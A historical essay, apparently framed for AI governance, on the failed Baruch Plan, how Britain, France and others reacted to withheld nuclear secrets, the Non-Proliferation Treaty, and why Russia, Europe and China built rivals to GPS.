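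The commission's scientists reported in the autumn that they saw no technical reason why control should be impossible, but the two sides hardly moved on the political questions. At the end of December 1946, ten of the commission's twelve members approved a report based largely on the American plan, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The vote had little practical value because the Security Council could not act on the report without Soviet consent. Baruch and his staff resigned soon afterwards. The commission produced two more reports, declared itself deadlocked in May 1948, and stopped work in November 1949, two months after Truman announced that the Soviet Union had tested a bomb.

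### Who would have been exposed, and when

Each government proposed an order of steps that put most of the early risk on the other.

| Step | What happens | Who is exposed if the other side cheats or quits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| American plan, 1 | The United States explains the basic science so that talks can proceed | The United States, slightly, since this might speed up the Soviet project |
| American plan, 2 | The Authority surveys uranium and thorium in every country | The Soviet Union, which reveals its resources while the United States keeps its bombs |
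| American plan, 3 | The Authority takes over mines and plants, and builds new plants in several countries | Mainly the Soviet Union, which has given up its own project while the United States is still armed |
| American plan, 4 | The United States stops making bombs and disposes of its stock | The United States, if the Soviet Union has a hidden project or seizes a plant |
| Soviet plan, 1 | All states ban the bomb, and the United States destroys its stock within three months | The United States, because no inspector can check whether Soviet work has stopped |
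| Soviet plan, 2 | Committees discuss how to verify the ban | The United States, because the Soviet Union can block or spin out the talks |
| Soviet plan, 3 | Inspectors make periodic visits to declared sites, and the veto remains | Both, because secret plants escape inspection |

The second step of the American plan was the hardest for Moscow to accept. Henry Wallace, the secretary of commerce, complained to Truman in July 1946 that the Soviet Union had only "two cards" to play: American ignorance of its scientific progress and of its uranium. Washington wanted to learn about both before deciding whether to continue with the plan. A survey would also have revealed targets for American bombers. Wallace's objection also applies to the Acheson-Lilienthal report, which put raw materials first because the Authority could do nothing useful until it controlled them. This order had a sound technical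 reason, but it also served American interests.

The Soviet plan would have weakened the United States less than the plan's opponents implied. Destroying the few American bombs would have left the plants, the bomb material and the people who knew how to make more, so it would not have made the Soviet Union much safer either. The American delegate made this point in 1947, saying that the real problem was control of the nuclear material inside the bombs. The Soviet delegate refused to discuss control apart from destruction, and the commission could not agree on what "destruction" meant.

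The American offer was credible only if Moscow believed that the United States would give up its bombs at the end of the process. Nothing would have forced the United States to do so, and at any stage it could have declared that the controls were not yet effective and kept its bombs. The Soviet promise had a similar weakness, since nobody could have checked it when the Americans had to act on it.

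### Why the talks failed

The fullest modern assessment is *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021), by a historian and a political scientist looking for lessons about AI. They call the plan's failure overdetermined, meaning that several causes were each probably enough to produce it. They do not think agreement was close, and find it amazing that the debate got as far as it did. They attribute this to the fear of atomic war, the recent experience of a catastrophic war, the general enthusiasm for new international institutions, and the prestige of the scientists who campaigned for control.

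Some historians see the offer as cynical from the start, and there is good evidence that some of the people involved were. According to Zaidi and Dafoe, Baruch and his team thought their plan conceded as much as the United States safely could, and they preferred no agreement to a softer one because they expected American dominance to last for decades. Truman wrote to Baruch in July 1946 that the country should not "throw away our gun" until it was sure nobody else could arm. By the middle of that year the administration was negotiating mainly so that the Soviet Union would take the blame for failure. But the consultants who designed the Authority before Baruch's team took over seem to have believed in it, as did many of the scientists who supported them.

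The strongest explanation for the Soviet refusal is that Stalin was determined to have a bomb regardless. He had ordered a crash programme ten months before Baruch spoke. He did not seem to fear an arms race, opposed foreign inspectors on Soviet soil, and valued the talks for propaganda and for any American information he could get from them. The University of Maryland Digital Archive's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy*, a collection of Soviet documents, shows that Stalin and Molotov followed the talks closely without necessarily thinking an agreement possible or desirable. Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would never have given up the project, but added that Stalin understood Truman would not give up atomic weapons either. If so, the Soviets refused partly because they expected the Americans to keep their weapons, and Truman's letter to Baruch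 suggests they were right.

Soviet officials also distrusted the international body that would control atomic energy. The physicist Dmitri Skobeltsyn, who advised their delegation, warned in 1946 that any such organisation would in reality probably be American. The Soviet Union expected to lose every vote, so a share in control was worth little to it. The voting partly supported Skobeltsyn's warning. The commission approved the American plan almost unchanged, and in 1948 the General Assembly backed it by 40 votes to 6.

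Secrecy did most of its damage in Washington. Groves controlled the information about the bomb and used it to win arguments, and Truman believed in a long monopoly largely because of him. Bush and James Conant, the president of Harvard, had warned in September 1944 that other countries could catch up within four years, but the secrecy rules kept such doubts out of the debate. Most people did not know how few bombs the United States had to bargain with. In January 1946 military planners drew up an attack on 17 Soviet cities that required 196 bombs, and Truman was visibly shocked in 1947 to learn how many there really were. News of Soviet atomic spies in February 1946 turned the public and Congress further against sharing. Better information might have made American officials more willing to compromise, but Zaidi and Dafoe think that credible news of Soviet progress might also have triggered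 a preventive war.

Muddle explains some of the worst decisions, among them the quarrel over the veto. Acheson and the journalist Walter Lippmann pointed out that the veto hardly mattered, because if a great power broke the treaty, the others could go to war without a Security Council vote. Baruch had promoted his position on the veto so hard at home that he could not give it up, and the Soviets could reject the plan by defending the UN Charter without having to discuss inspection. Wu sees a missed opportunity in 1947, when the Soviets proposed that the control body could take decisions by majority vote "in appropriate cases" and nobody explored what they meant. She blames Baruch, but he had resigned by then, so the rigidity must have continued after he left.

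She also finds that American planners spent much more effort on making the system work than on making it acceptable to Moscow. Acheson's committee and the consultants hardly discussed what the Soviets would need. Zaidi and Dafoe doubt that more orderly policymaking would have changed the result. This seems right, because the disorder does not explain Stalin's attitude to inspectors.

The tests at Bikini probably had little effect on the Soviet position. On 1 and 25 July 1946, while the commission was meeting, American forces exploded two atomic bombs among old warships at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. The tests can only have made the offer look less sincere, but Gromyko had presented his rival plan twelve days before the first one, and his main demands did not change afterwards. Zaidi and Dafoe mention the tests only as a product of rivalry between the American armed services.

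Good faith on both sides would not have solved the problem of inspection. To assure Washington that there was no secret Soviet bomb project, inspectors would have had to travel widely and look closely, and they would have learned where the Soviet Union was weak and what to bomb. Looser inspection would have been safe for Moscow but would not have reassured Washington. Zaidi and Dafoe find it hard to imagine any level of access that would have satisfied one government without appearing to threaten the survival of the other.

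### Could a better offer have worked?

A group called the Coalition for a Baruch Plan for AI is campaigning for an international treaty on advanced AI.

The argument that an agreement was possible starts with what the United States never tried. It did not make Stimson's direct approach, stop production while it negotiated, or offer to expose its own secrets at the same time as the Soviet Union exposed its own. It could have dropped the demand about the veto and given up almost nothing. A pause in production would also have sacrificed little, at least at first. Stopping for all of 1947 would have meant four fewer bombs and the loss of some material and design work. Wu reports a more ambitious idea, that the Soviets might have been somewhat more flexible on inspectors if the United States had recognized eastern Europe as their sphere of influence.

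The case that the plan would still have failed is that these changes would have removed Soviet objections without changing Soviet motives. Stalin wanted a bomb, expected to get one, and would not let foreigners roam the country. A pause would have reassured him only if Soviet inspectors could check it at the American plants at Oak Ridge and Hanford, and Congress would have been very unlikely to agree to that. Zaidi and Dafoe think success required a very different world. Their examples include Stalin's death in 1945 and more accommodating successors, much less conflict over Europe and Asia, rough equality in both atomic and conventional forces, leaders who cared far more about the distant future, and an American attack or threat that stopped the Soviet project. They add that even a signed agreement might soon have broken down.

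Officials on both sides could reasonably see cooperation as a risk. American negotiators risked slowing their own programme, revealing the secret effort to buy up the world's uranium, and offending allies, as Byrnes did when he bargained with Moscow without the French. Soviet leaders feared that inspection would help an attacker and that openness would weaken the regime. A better offer would have had to reduce several of these risks at once.

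The more convincing view is that no American proposal in 1946 could have stopped the Soviet bomb. However, the evidence about Stalin is thinner than the evidence about Washington, and Zaidi and Dafoe say they had far less historical work on the Soviet side to draw on. The failure of the Baruch Plan doesn't settle the question either, because even a Soviet leader who wanted a deal would have had good reasons to reject this one. Stimson's aim was more modest. He expected the Soviets to get the bomb in any case and wanted to improve relations before they did, so the failure of Baruch's much more demanding plan is little evidence of whether Stimson's approach would have worked.

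Later agreements required less than the Baruch Plan. The Soviet Union eventually accepted international inspection of civilian nuclear plants in other countries, first through the International Atomic Energy Agency, which grew out of Eisenhower's Atoms for Peace programme, and then under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. By then it had a large arsenal of its own, and neither arrangement required it to admit inspectors to its weapons plants.

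## How allies reacted when atomic secrets were withheld

Britain had a stronger claim to American atomic secrets than any other country, because it had started the first serious bomb project. In March 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two émigré physicists in Birmingham, calculated that a bomb would need far less uranium than anyone had thought. A government committee judged a bomb practicable in July 1941. According to the British Academy's *Chronology*, Sir John Anderson, the minister in charge, advised Churchill a year later that the work had grown so large and expensive that it would have to move to the United States.

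Churchill and Roosevelt agreed terms for atomic cooperation at Quebec on 19 August 1943. Neither country would use the bomb against the other, and each would need the other's consent to use it against anyone else or to pass information to a third country. Scientists working on the same problem would exchange ideas freely, while a joint committee would decide case by case what to share about large plants. In September 1944, at Roosevelt's home at Hyde Park, the two leaders promised full military and commercial collaboration after Japan's defeat, until both governments agreed to end it.

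Roosevelt and Churchill had made their agreements on atomic cooperation in secret. Roosevelt died in April 1945, Congress knew nothing of the agreements, and American officials could not at first find their copy of the Hyde Park paper. Clement Attlee, who replaced Churchill that July, tried to renew the partnership. In November he, Truman and the Canadian prime minister signed a memorandum calling for "full and effective cooperation". *Background Information re United States-United Kingdom Atomic Energy Relations*, an internal State Department memorandum by Arneson, describes how little this achieved. When the British asked for help with a plutonium plant, American officials replied that they would have to register any new agreement with the United Nations, which might upset the talks on international control. Truman told Attlee that "full and effective cooperation" covered only basic science,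 and that nobody had told him otherwise when he signed.

The US Congress then put the refusal into law with the *Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, known as the McMahon Act after its Senate sponsor. The Act prohibited any exchange with other nations on industrial uses of atomic energy until Congress declared that effective international safeguards existed. Passing on secret data with intent to injure the United States could be punished by death. The only safeguards then under discussion were those of the Baruch Plan, so Britain's access to American knowledge now depended on a deal with Stalin. Years later, McMahon told Churchill that if he had seen the Quebec Agreement, there would have been no such Act.

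### Britain builds its own bomb

In October 1946 a British cabinet committee discussed whether to build a uranium enrichment plant for £30 to £40 million. Hugh Dalton, the chancellor, and Stafford Cripps, the trade minister, thought the country could not afford it. Michael Perrin, an atomic energy official, recalled on BBC television in 1982 that Ernest Bevin, the foreign secretary, answered, "We've got to have this thing over here, whatever it costs," and wanted a Union Jack on top of it. Perrin said Bevin was angry at the way James Byrnes, the US secretary of state, had just spoken to him and did not want any later foreign secretary to go through the same. On 8 January 1947 Clement Attlee, the prime minister, and five ministers, without Dalton or Cripps, authorised work on the bomb. The UK government's *What's the Context?* (2022) notes that the formal minutes of that meeting record Bevin's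 views in more measured terms.

Britain wanted its own atomic bomb before the McMahon Act. Attlee told ministers in August 1945 that the answer to an atomic bomb on London was an atomic bomb on another great city, and his committee approved a plutonium reactor that December, eight months before the Act. But the American refusal to share removed the cheaper alternative, and NATO did not yet exist, so no ally had promised to protect Britain with nuclear weapons. According to a British Academy commentary, there was scarcely any trace in British thinking, then or later, of the idea that a great nation should not put its ultimate trust in anyone else. Continued sharing might therefore have kept Britain as a junior partner for longer, although Attlee's views in 1945 suggest that it would eventually have wanted its own weapons.

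Withholding atomic secrets also created a problem for the United States. Britain was entitled to half of the uranium that the two countries bought together, and by 1947 it had far more than it needed while the American programme was short of it. In January 1948 Washington got most of the ore in exchange for limited cooperation in nine technical areas. The deal also replaced the Quebec Agreement, ending Britain's right to a say over the use of the American bomb.

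Britain tested its first atomic bomb off the coast of Australia on 3 October 1952, three years after the first Soviet test. Congress had withheld atomic secrets from Britain, a US ally, but Klaus Fuchs, who had gone to Los Alamos with the British team, had already given many of them to the Soviet Union.

The United States eased its limits on sharing atomic secrets with Britain once Britain had largely overcome them. Britain tested a thermonuclear device in May 1957, and on 24 October, three weeks after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first satellite, Eisenhower agreed to seek a change in the law. In his *Special Message to the Congress Transmitting Agreement With the United Kingdom* (1958), he repeated his complaint that barriers to sharing made allies waste effort on problems their friends had already solved. The two governments signed an agreement on 3 July 1958. The amended law,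 still in the US Code under *International cooperation*, allows the president to exchange weapons data only with a nation that has made "substantial progress in the development of atomic weapons".

Congress set that condition because helping a country that already had the bomb would not create another nuclear power. But it also meant that an ally could get American designs if it had built a bomb against Washington's wishes, and could not if it had held back to please Washington.

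Britain soon depended on the United States again, this time for missiles. It cancelled its own rocket in 1960 and ordered an American one, Skybolt, which the Kennedy administration cancelled in December 1962. Prime Minister Harold Macmillan obtained Polaris submarine missiles instead. Edward Heath told colleagues that the affair had shown how dependent Britain was, and the defence minister said the country could not afford to develop a fallback from scratch. The access order of June 2026 exposed foreign users of Anthropic's models to a similar risk.

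### France and the offers it refused

The United States had kept France out of the Manhattan Project, and France had no wartime promise to appeal to. The French government set up its own atomic energy commission in October 1945. *The Role of French Nuclear Deterrence* (Vigilant, 2026) traces the wish for independence back to 1940, when France collapsed within weeks and its allies could not save it. The government of Pierre Mendès-France decided on a weapons programme in 1954, and a later government set 1960 as the date for a test. Charles de Gaulle confirmed the existing plan after he returned to power in June 1958.

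In *Le choix atomique de la France (1945-1958)*, Vaïsse (1992) argues that competition among allies influenced France's decision to build the bomb more than the enemy did, and that the Suez crisis made the decision clearer. In November 1956 Britain and France invaded Egypt to retake the Suez Canal. The Soviet premier threatened Paris and London with rockets, and American pressure forced both countries to withdraw. French leaders concluded that they needed their own deterrent. The British suffered the same humiliation but worked to repair relations with Washington, which led to the 1958 agreement. Suez therefore explains the French bomb only together with France's older distrust of relying on allies.

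In Paris in 1961, de Gaulle told Kennedy that NATO had rested on an American nuclear monopoly that no longer existed. Now that each superpower could destroy the other, he argued, the United States would find it extremely hard to use nuclear weapons to defend Europe. He also said that France had recovered some national ambition and that its people would not obey a state that did not run its own defence (US State Department, *Memorandum of Conversation*, 1961).

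Kennedy replied that if France could not trust the American guarantee, the Germans might not trust a French one. De Gaulle answered that the Rhine was much narrower than the Atlantic. The question arose again in March 2026, when President Macron offered to include European allies in French nuclear exercises and possibly station French strategic forces on their soil. Eight governments agreed to talk. Chevreuil (2025) notes that Europeans had long seen such discussions as risky, because they might signal doubt about the American commitment and so help to erode it. The French president alone will still decide whether to use the weapons, so Kennedy's objection applies to Macron's offer.

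France tested its first bomb in the Algerian Sahara on 13 February 1960. In the late 1950s the United States had offered to place missiles in Europe while keeping control over their use. According to the Wilson Center, a Washington research institute, it hoped a firmer security guarantee would keep its European allies from building their own weapons. De Gaulle wanted a French role in decisions about using nuclear weapons, and Dillon, in *Memorandum From Acting Secretary of State Dillon to President Eisenhower*, advised that the United States was unwilling or unable to meet his demands in full.

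Vigilant writes that Kennedy flatly refused French requests for joint control and technical help in 1961. In the American record of Kennedy's conversation with de Gaulle, however, de Gaulle says he is not asking for weapons or help, because no state, France included, would hand over anything so frightful. France had probably made its requests earlier, and de Gaulle had probably given up on them by then.

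The most generous offer came in December 1962, when Kennedy proposed to sell France Polaris missiles on terms similar to Britain's, as part of a NATO force. De Gaulle turned it down on 14 January 1963. In the recording *Conférence de presse de Charles De Gaulle* (Courrière, 1963), he says that France had neither the submarines to launch the missiles nor the warheads to arm them, and that by the time it had both, it would probably have its own missiles. TIME's *France* reported that French warheads weighed twice as much as Polaris could carry. Another American proposal, a fleet with mixed crews from several NATO countries, never won wide support among the allies. These schemes would have given France more weapons or a larger role, but none would have let it decide alone. France had also tested its own bomb by 1963, so it had an alternative to the American offers.

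The Wilson Center's *U.S. Secret Assistance to the French Nuclear Program, 1969-1975* shows that Nixon later helped the French programme in secret. As with Britain, American help came after France had shown it could build nuclear weapons on its own.

The Soviet Union had the same trouble with China. Moscow promised Beijing a sample bomb in October 1957 and withdrew the promise in June 1959. The Chinese continued their program, code-named their first bomb 596 after the year and month of the refusal, and tested it in October 1964.

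### A bargain for everyone else

Eisenhower had already begun to offer other countries something in place of the bomb. In his "Atoms for Peace" speech to the United Nations on 8 December 1953, he proposed that the nuclear powers give uranium to an international agency for use in medicine, farming and electricity generation. Congress changed the law in 1954 to allow cooperation on civil reactors, and the United States began to supply research reactors and fuel and train foreign scientists. Recipients promised not to use the help for weapons. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which opened in 1957, had to promote civil nuclear technology and check that nobody diverted it to military use. Unlike the Baruch Plan, Eisenhower's scheme left dangerous plants under national control and offered the benefits early, which made it much easier to accept.

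The Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature in July 1968. It recognised the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China as nuclear powers because they had tested weapons before 1967. All other members promised never to acquire nuclear weapons and to accept IAEA inspections. In return they received a right to peaceful nuclear technology, a promise of help with it, and a commitment by the nuclear powers to negotiate towards disarmament. Members also gained some assurance that their neighbours would not build the bomb, which probably mattered more to many of them than help with reactors.

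Both superpowers wanted the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Hatz reports an argument that it became possible only once each could destroy the other and both gained from keeping the number of nuclear powers small. Coe and Vaynman, whose work is reviewed in an H-Diplo/ISSF discussion, describe American and Soviet policy as collusion, meant to share the burden of enforcement and to stop either side from exploiting the other's restraint. The treaty was weak in its early years, according to Bunk, a website on American history. South Africa joined only in 1991 and France and China in 1992, while India, Israel and Pakistan have never joined.

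The nuclear powers did not disarm. The American arsenal had passed its peak by 1968 but still held tens of thousands of warheads, and the Soviet arsenal kept growing until the mid-1980s. No member left the Non-Proliferation Treaty in protest. Scheinman (2021), in *Crossing the Nonproliferation-Disarmament Divide*, finds only thin evidence that steps towards disarmament produce specific results in stopping the spread of weapons. The promise of disarmament may still have made it easier for governments to sign a treaty that gave them second-class status, but there is little sign that progress on disarmament kept them from building bombs.

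### How far sharing, protection and pressure each mattered

*When Did (and Didn't) States Proliferate?* (Bleek, 2017) counts 31 states that at least explored a nuclear weapons programme and ten that acquired deliverable weapons. Two summaries of the study disagree on whether 16 or 17 states launched a programme. On either figure, almost half of the states that considered a programme never launched one, and six or seven of those that did stopped short of a usable weapon. South Africa built a small arsenal in the 1980s and dismantled it in the 1990s. These numbers do not show why states stopped, and the main explanations overlap.

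Being denied atomic secrets was not enough on its own to make a country build a bomb. Canada took part in the wartime project, had its own reactors soon afterwards, and lost access under the McMahon Act just as Britain did, yet it never built one. Britain, France and China, which did build bombs, also saw themselves as great powers and had reasons to doubt that anyone else would protect them. Canada had no great-power ambitions and could count on American protection because of its position.

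A security guarantee is a promise to defend another state, here with nuclear weapons if necessary, so that that state does not need its own. Of the countries to which the United States made this promise, only Britain and France built the bomb, and Britain had decided to do so before NATO existed. West Germany renounced the production of nuclear weapons in 1954 and accepted American ones on its soil, under American control. Guarantees therefore look very effective, but the United States was also pressing its allies not to build.

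South Korea started a nuclear weapons programme because it feared losing American protection. The United States withdrew one of its two divisions from the country in 1971, and President Park Chung-hee secretly began work on a bomb. He arranged to buy a French plant that could extract plutonium from reactor fuel, but cancelled the purchase in January 1976 after American officials warned him that it would endanger both loans for his power reactors and the alliance itself. That warning helped to stop the programme. The United States also made Taiwan stop its weapons work, in the 1970s and again in 1988.

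Such pressure worked on states with something to lose. India, Israel, Pakistan and South Africa had no comparable security guarantee, and all four built weapons. France had a guarantee but risked little by defying Washington, because the United States could hardly defend West Germany without defending France as well. When de Gaulle pulled France out of NATO's military command in 1966, it kept most of its American protection.

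The type of promise matters too. Ukraine gave up the Soviet warheads on its territory in the 1990s, and in 1994 the United States, Britain and Russia gave it assurances about its borders and security. The assurances did not commit anyone to fight for Ukraine, and Russia invaded in 2014 and again in 2022.

Nuclear powers could also put pressure on suppliers. Gheorghe (2019), in *Proliferation and the Logic of the Nuclear Market*, argues that the United States and the Soviet Union blocked competition among sellers that might otherwise have spread the bomb, and that the conditions that let them do so may be eroding. Such pressure could be hard to apply to a country pursuing its own nuclear programme, such as France. In the late 1950s France agreed to supply Israel with a reactor and a plutonium plant at Dimona, which became the basis of the Israeli weapons programme.

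### Whether civil help spread the bomb

The strongest evidence against Atoms for Peace comes from India. In 1956 Canada agreed to supply India with a research reactor, and the United States provided the heavy water to run it. India promised to use them only for peaceful purposes, but no inspectors checked. American laboratories trained more than a thousand Indian scientists. On 18 May 1974 India exploded a nuclear device made with plutonium from the Canadian reactor and called the test peaceful.

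Civil nuclear work also contributed to weapons programmes outside India. Lumen Learning's *Nuclear Proliferation*, a university course text, says that many scientists trained under the programme later worked on secret weapons projects in their home countries. Pakistan's enrichment programme relied on centrifuge designs that Abdul Qadeer Khan took from the Netherlands, where he had worked for a contractor to a civil enrichment company. In *Spreading Temptation*, a 2009 statistical study, the political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann found that countries that received civil nuclear help were more likely to start weapons programmes.

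One reply is that help with the reactor did not create India's motive for building a bomb. China had defeated India in 1962 and tested a bomb in 1964, and Indian governments had failed to get a nuclear guarantee from the great powers. Denying India the reactor would probably have delayed its test, perhaps by years, but would not have removed the reason for it. The same problem affects the statistics, since a government that wants a bomb has a reason to ask for reactors.

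Most countries with nuclear power never built weapons. In *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*, the political scientist Nicholas Miller argues that an energy programme makes secret weapons work easier to detect and sanctions more damaging. He attributes both effects largely to the policies of governments that feared the spread of the bomb. His argument supports civil nuclear help that comes with inspections and a credible threat to cut off supplies, but it offers little support for the early terms on which India got its reactor, which lacked inspections.

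The type of technology a supplier sells also matters. *Exporting the Bomb* (Kroenig, 2009) studies transfers of sensitive technology, the kind that brings a state close to having bomb material. Dimona's plutonium plant is an example. A power reactor that runs on imported fuel under inspection helps its owner much less in getting that material.

Canada ended its nuclear cooperation with India after India's 1974 nuclear test, and the main exporters formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group to agree on stricter rules. They later refused to sell reactors or fuel to any country outside the five recognised nuclear powers that did not open all its nuclear plants to inspection. In 2008, at American urging, they exempted India, which had kept its weapons and had never signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

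## GPS and the rival navigation systems

The United States shared satellite navigation far more freely than it had shared nuclear technology. Anyone with a receiver could use the Global Positioning System (GPS) without paying a fee, signing a treaty or admitting inspectors. Russia, the European Union, China and India still built their own systems.

Each GPS satellite carries an atomic clock and broadcasts the time and its own position from about 20,000 kilometres up. A receiver measures how long the signal took to arrive, and since radio waves travel at a known speed, the delay gives the distance to the satellite. The receiver needs three satellites to fix its position and a fourth to work out the error in its own cheap clock, because an error of a millionth of a second puts the distance wrong by 300 metres.

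The American military built GPS for itself. In 1983 the Soviet Union shot down a Korean airliner that had strayed into its airspace, killing all 269 people on board, and President Reagan responded by promising the signal to civilians everywhere, as Ellis (2023) recounts in *BeiDou*. The Pentagon feared that enemies would use the free signal against American forces, so it deliberately added errors to the civil signal through a feature called Selective Availability. American forces and chosen allies kept the precise signal, while everyone else got a position accurate to about 100 metres.

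Civil users could partly correct the errors that the US government put into the GPS signal. A ground station that knows its own location can measure the error and broadcast a correction. Another branch of the same government, the Coast Guard, ran such a service for ships, accurate to between one and three metres.

### From a promise to a missing feature

President Clinton ended Selective Availability, the deliberate degradation of civilian GPS signals, just after midnight, Washington time, on 2 May 2000. Officials at the White House's *Press Briefing by Neal Lane* (2000) said civilian GPS error would fall from 100 metres to between 10 and 20. At a station in Erlanger, Kentucky, 95 per cent of readings fell within 45 metres of the centre on 1 May and within 6.3 metres on 3 May, according to the US government page *Data From the First Week Without Selective Availability*.

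The Pentagon gave up Selective Availability, which degraded the GPS signal worldwide, only when it had a substitute. Arthur Money, an assistant secretary of defence, told reporters that the one thing holding up the decision had been whether the military could deny GPS to an enemy in a particular area. A test early in 2000 convinced him that it could.

When a reporter asked whether rival systems had prompted the decision to end Selective Availability, James Baker, head of the US weather and oceans agency, said they were not really a driver. Ellis thinks the administration did hope to weaken the case for the European and Russian projects. Talks in 1998 support her view, because American negotiators offered to end Selective Availability if Europe adopted GPS as its standard. But Clinton had already promised in 1996 to end it by 2006, so they were offering Europe something it would have got anyway.

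In 2000 the government said only that it did not intend to use Selective Availability again. Money described the change as a software fix, so a later president could have reversed it with a command to the satellites. Six days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, the agencies in charge of GPS felt they had to announce that the policy still stood. In the same notice, reproduced on the government's page *Selective Availability*, they reminded users that GPS answered to the national command authorities.

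In September 2007 President Bush agreed to stop buying GPS satellites with Selective Availability, the feature that let the US deliberately degrade the civilian signal. The White House's *Statement by the Press Secretary* (2007) said this would remove a source of uncertainty that had worried civil users worldwide. Earlier that year, an official advisory board had warned that keeping the feature bred mistrust abroad while alternatives to GPS were emerging, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine.

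In the 2000 statement, the United States told foreign users what it intended to do. The 2007 decision went further by limiting what it could do, because nobody can switch on a feature that a satellite does not have. The decision is therefore a foreclosure guarantee, though a slow and narrow one. The first of the new satellites did not reach orbit until 2018, and the older ones kept the feature. The United States can also still deny the signal in a war zone and decide whether its satellites broadcast a civil signal at all.

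### Russia's military counterpart

The Soviet Union began work on its own system, GLONASS, in 1976, three years after the United States started on GPS. It wanted the system for the same military uses, such as guiding weapons, and no American policy on civil access to GPS could have met that need. The Russian military still runs GLONASS.

Russia completed GLONASS, its constellation of 24 satellites, in 1996 and then let it decay. Only seven satellites still worked in 2002, and full service did not return until December 2011, according to *BeiDou* (Millner, Maksim and Huhmann, 2022). The collapse followed the end of the Soviet Union and the economic crisis of the 1990s, so it is weak evidence about the effect of American generosity. Russia also used GLONASS to win partners. It let China use the system for guided weapons under an agreement in 2000 and offered India its high-precision signal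 in 2010.

### Why Europe built Galileo

The European case is the best test of whether free access deters rivals, because the Europeans were American allies and already had the signal. In *The Politics of Galileo*, Lembke (2001) argues that opening GPS to civilians helped to create the European programme. Officials had assumed that a military system would stay closed, so they had little reason to build a civil one. Once airlines and other businesses began to rely on GPS, Europe had a market to compete for and began to worry about its dependence on an American system. Wars close to the EU's borders in the 1990s increased that worry.

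The European Commission's *Galileo* (1999) gave three main reasons for building a separate system. Without one, Europe would have no control over signals its safety services relied on. A monopoly supplier could change the service or start charging for it, and Europe might then be unable to develop an alternative quickly. European companies would also struggle in a market that the Commission expected to reach €40 billion a year by 2005. The Commission estimated that the satellites and ground stations would cost €2.2 to €2.9 billion.

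The Commission had first tried to share GPS, asking for firm guarantees against disruption, a part in designing and running the system, and a full role in controlling it. The United States refused joint control, mainly for military reasons. It offered instead to consider declaring its intent to keep the signal free, end Selective Availability and give notice before withdrawing the service, if Europe adopted GPS as a global standard. Europe, like France with nuclear weapons, had asked for a say in decisions and was offered promises about them. Japan, by contrast, joined the United States in 1998 in recognising GPS as a global standard.

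European governments disagreed about how much independence mattered. France, Italy and Spain saw Galileo as a strategic project, while Germany, Britain and the Netherlands wanted a commercial one, partly funded by private money. In December 2000, seven months after the GPS signal improved, EU transport ministers put off a firm commitment to Galileo. Lembke attributes the delay to unsettled questions about funding, security and management.

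American objections sharpened in December 2001, when Paul Wolfowitz, the deputy defence secretary, wrote to several European defence ministers about M-code, a new military GPS signal. The EU planned to put Galileo's encrypted government signal on overlapping frequencies. In a war, the United States wanted to jam every signal an enemy might use without losing its own, which it could not do if the two shared a band. AFP's *US Warns EU Above Galileo's Possible Military Conflicts* (2001) quotes Wolfowitz as writing that "acceptable solutions can be found".

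The Commission replied that international rules allowed the overlap and that only users approved by European governments would be able to read the signal. In a note published in Times Higher Education as *Response to US action on frequencies to be used by Galileo* (2002), it said the American letter seemed meant to protect a world monopoly and that without Galileo, Europe would lose its autonomy in defence within 20 to 30 years. In the same month as the letter, President Chirac warned that the EU might be reduced to a "vassal". Ellis ties the remark to satellite navigation, but Agence Europe (2001) reported it as a complaint about Europe's low spending on space in general, though Chirac also called Galileo strategic in the same speech.

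Ministers approved Galileo in March 2002, less than four months after the letter. American pressure may have helped its supporters, who could now point to Washington's conduct as a reason for independence. But they had another strong argument, since Europe would lose the frequencies it had applied for unless it had a satellite in orbit by February 2006. In a March 2002 statement, almost two years after the switch-off made GPS more accurate, the Commission still called GPS a monopoly on which Europe should not depend, according to Times Higher Education's *Commission warning 'rings alarm bell' for consequences of Galileo failure* (2002).

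The two sides settled the frequency dispute in an agreement signed in Ireland in June 2004. SpaceDaily reported that Europe had agreed the previous year to change the modulation of its government signal (how the signal spreads its energy across the band) so that it would no longer interfere with M-code. Both sides adopted a common design for their open civil signals, so that one receiver could use both systems. The *Agreement on the promotion, provision and use of Galileo and GPS*, published in the Official Journal of the European Union (2011), bars either side from restricting access to its open service "except for reasons of national security" and commits both to preventing hostile use of the signals while preserving service outside areas of fighting.

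Because of the exception, the treaty does not prevent the cutoff that the Europeans feared most. Their protection comes from having their own satellites. The United States secured the ability to jam Galileo in a war zone without jamming its own forces. It probably could not have got this if it had tried harder to stop Europe from building Galileo.

Galileo started service in 2016, eight years later than planned, and civilians run it.

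### China's route to BeiDou

China began studying satellite navigation in the 1980s and started its BeiDou project in 1994, according to Ran (2012), *Development of the BeiDou Navigation Satellite System*. Ran worked for the Chinese office in charge of BeiDou. The first version, which covered only China, began service in 2000 with two satellites. A user's terminal had to send out a signal, and a ground station calculated where the user was. In 1999, China began studying a second version, with receivers that only pick up signals, and construction started in 2004. It served the Asia-Pacific region from 2012. Global service began in 2018, and China launched the constellation's last satellite in June 2020.

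In 2003, while planning the second version of BeiDou, China accepted an EU invitation to take part in Galileo. The United States objected, and the EU later ended China's involvement. Millner and colleagues write that the partnership gave BeiDou its technological foundation. That seems too strong, because when China joined it already had a working regional system and had been studying the next one for four years. China may still have learned useful things from European engineers.

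*China's BeiDou Navigation Satellite System*, a 2016 white paper from China's State Council Information Office, lists independence as the programme's first principle. The paper also commits China to a free open service and compatibility with other systems. China copied the terms on which the United States offers GPS but refused to depend on them.

### Two doubtful origin stories

A popular account dates BeiDou to March 1996, when China fired missiles into the sea near Taiwan. The main source is a retired Chinese officer who spoke to Chan for *'Unforgettable humiliation' led to development of GPS equivalent*. He said that the first missile hit its target but that the army then lost track of the second and third, which he blamed on the United States cutting off GPS. Millner and colleagues repeat the story as fact. A later South China Morning Post article, *Was China's military modernisation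 driven by its 'humiliation' in 1996?*, mentions only "suggestions" that the American military was responsible.

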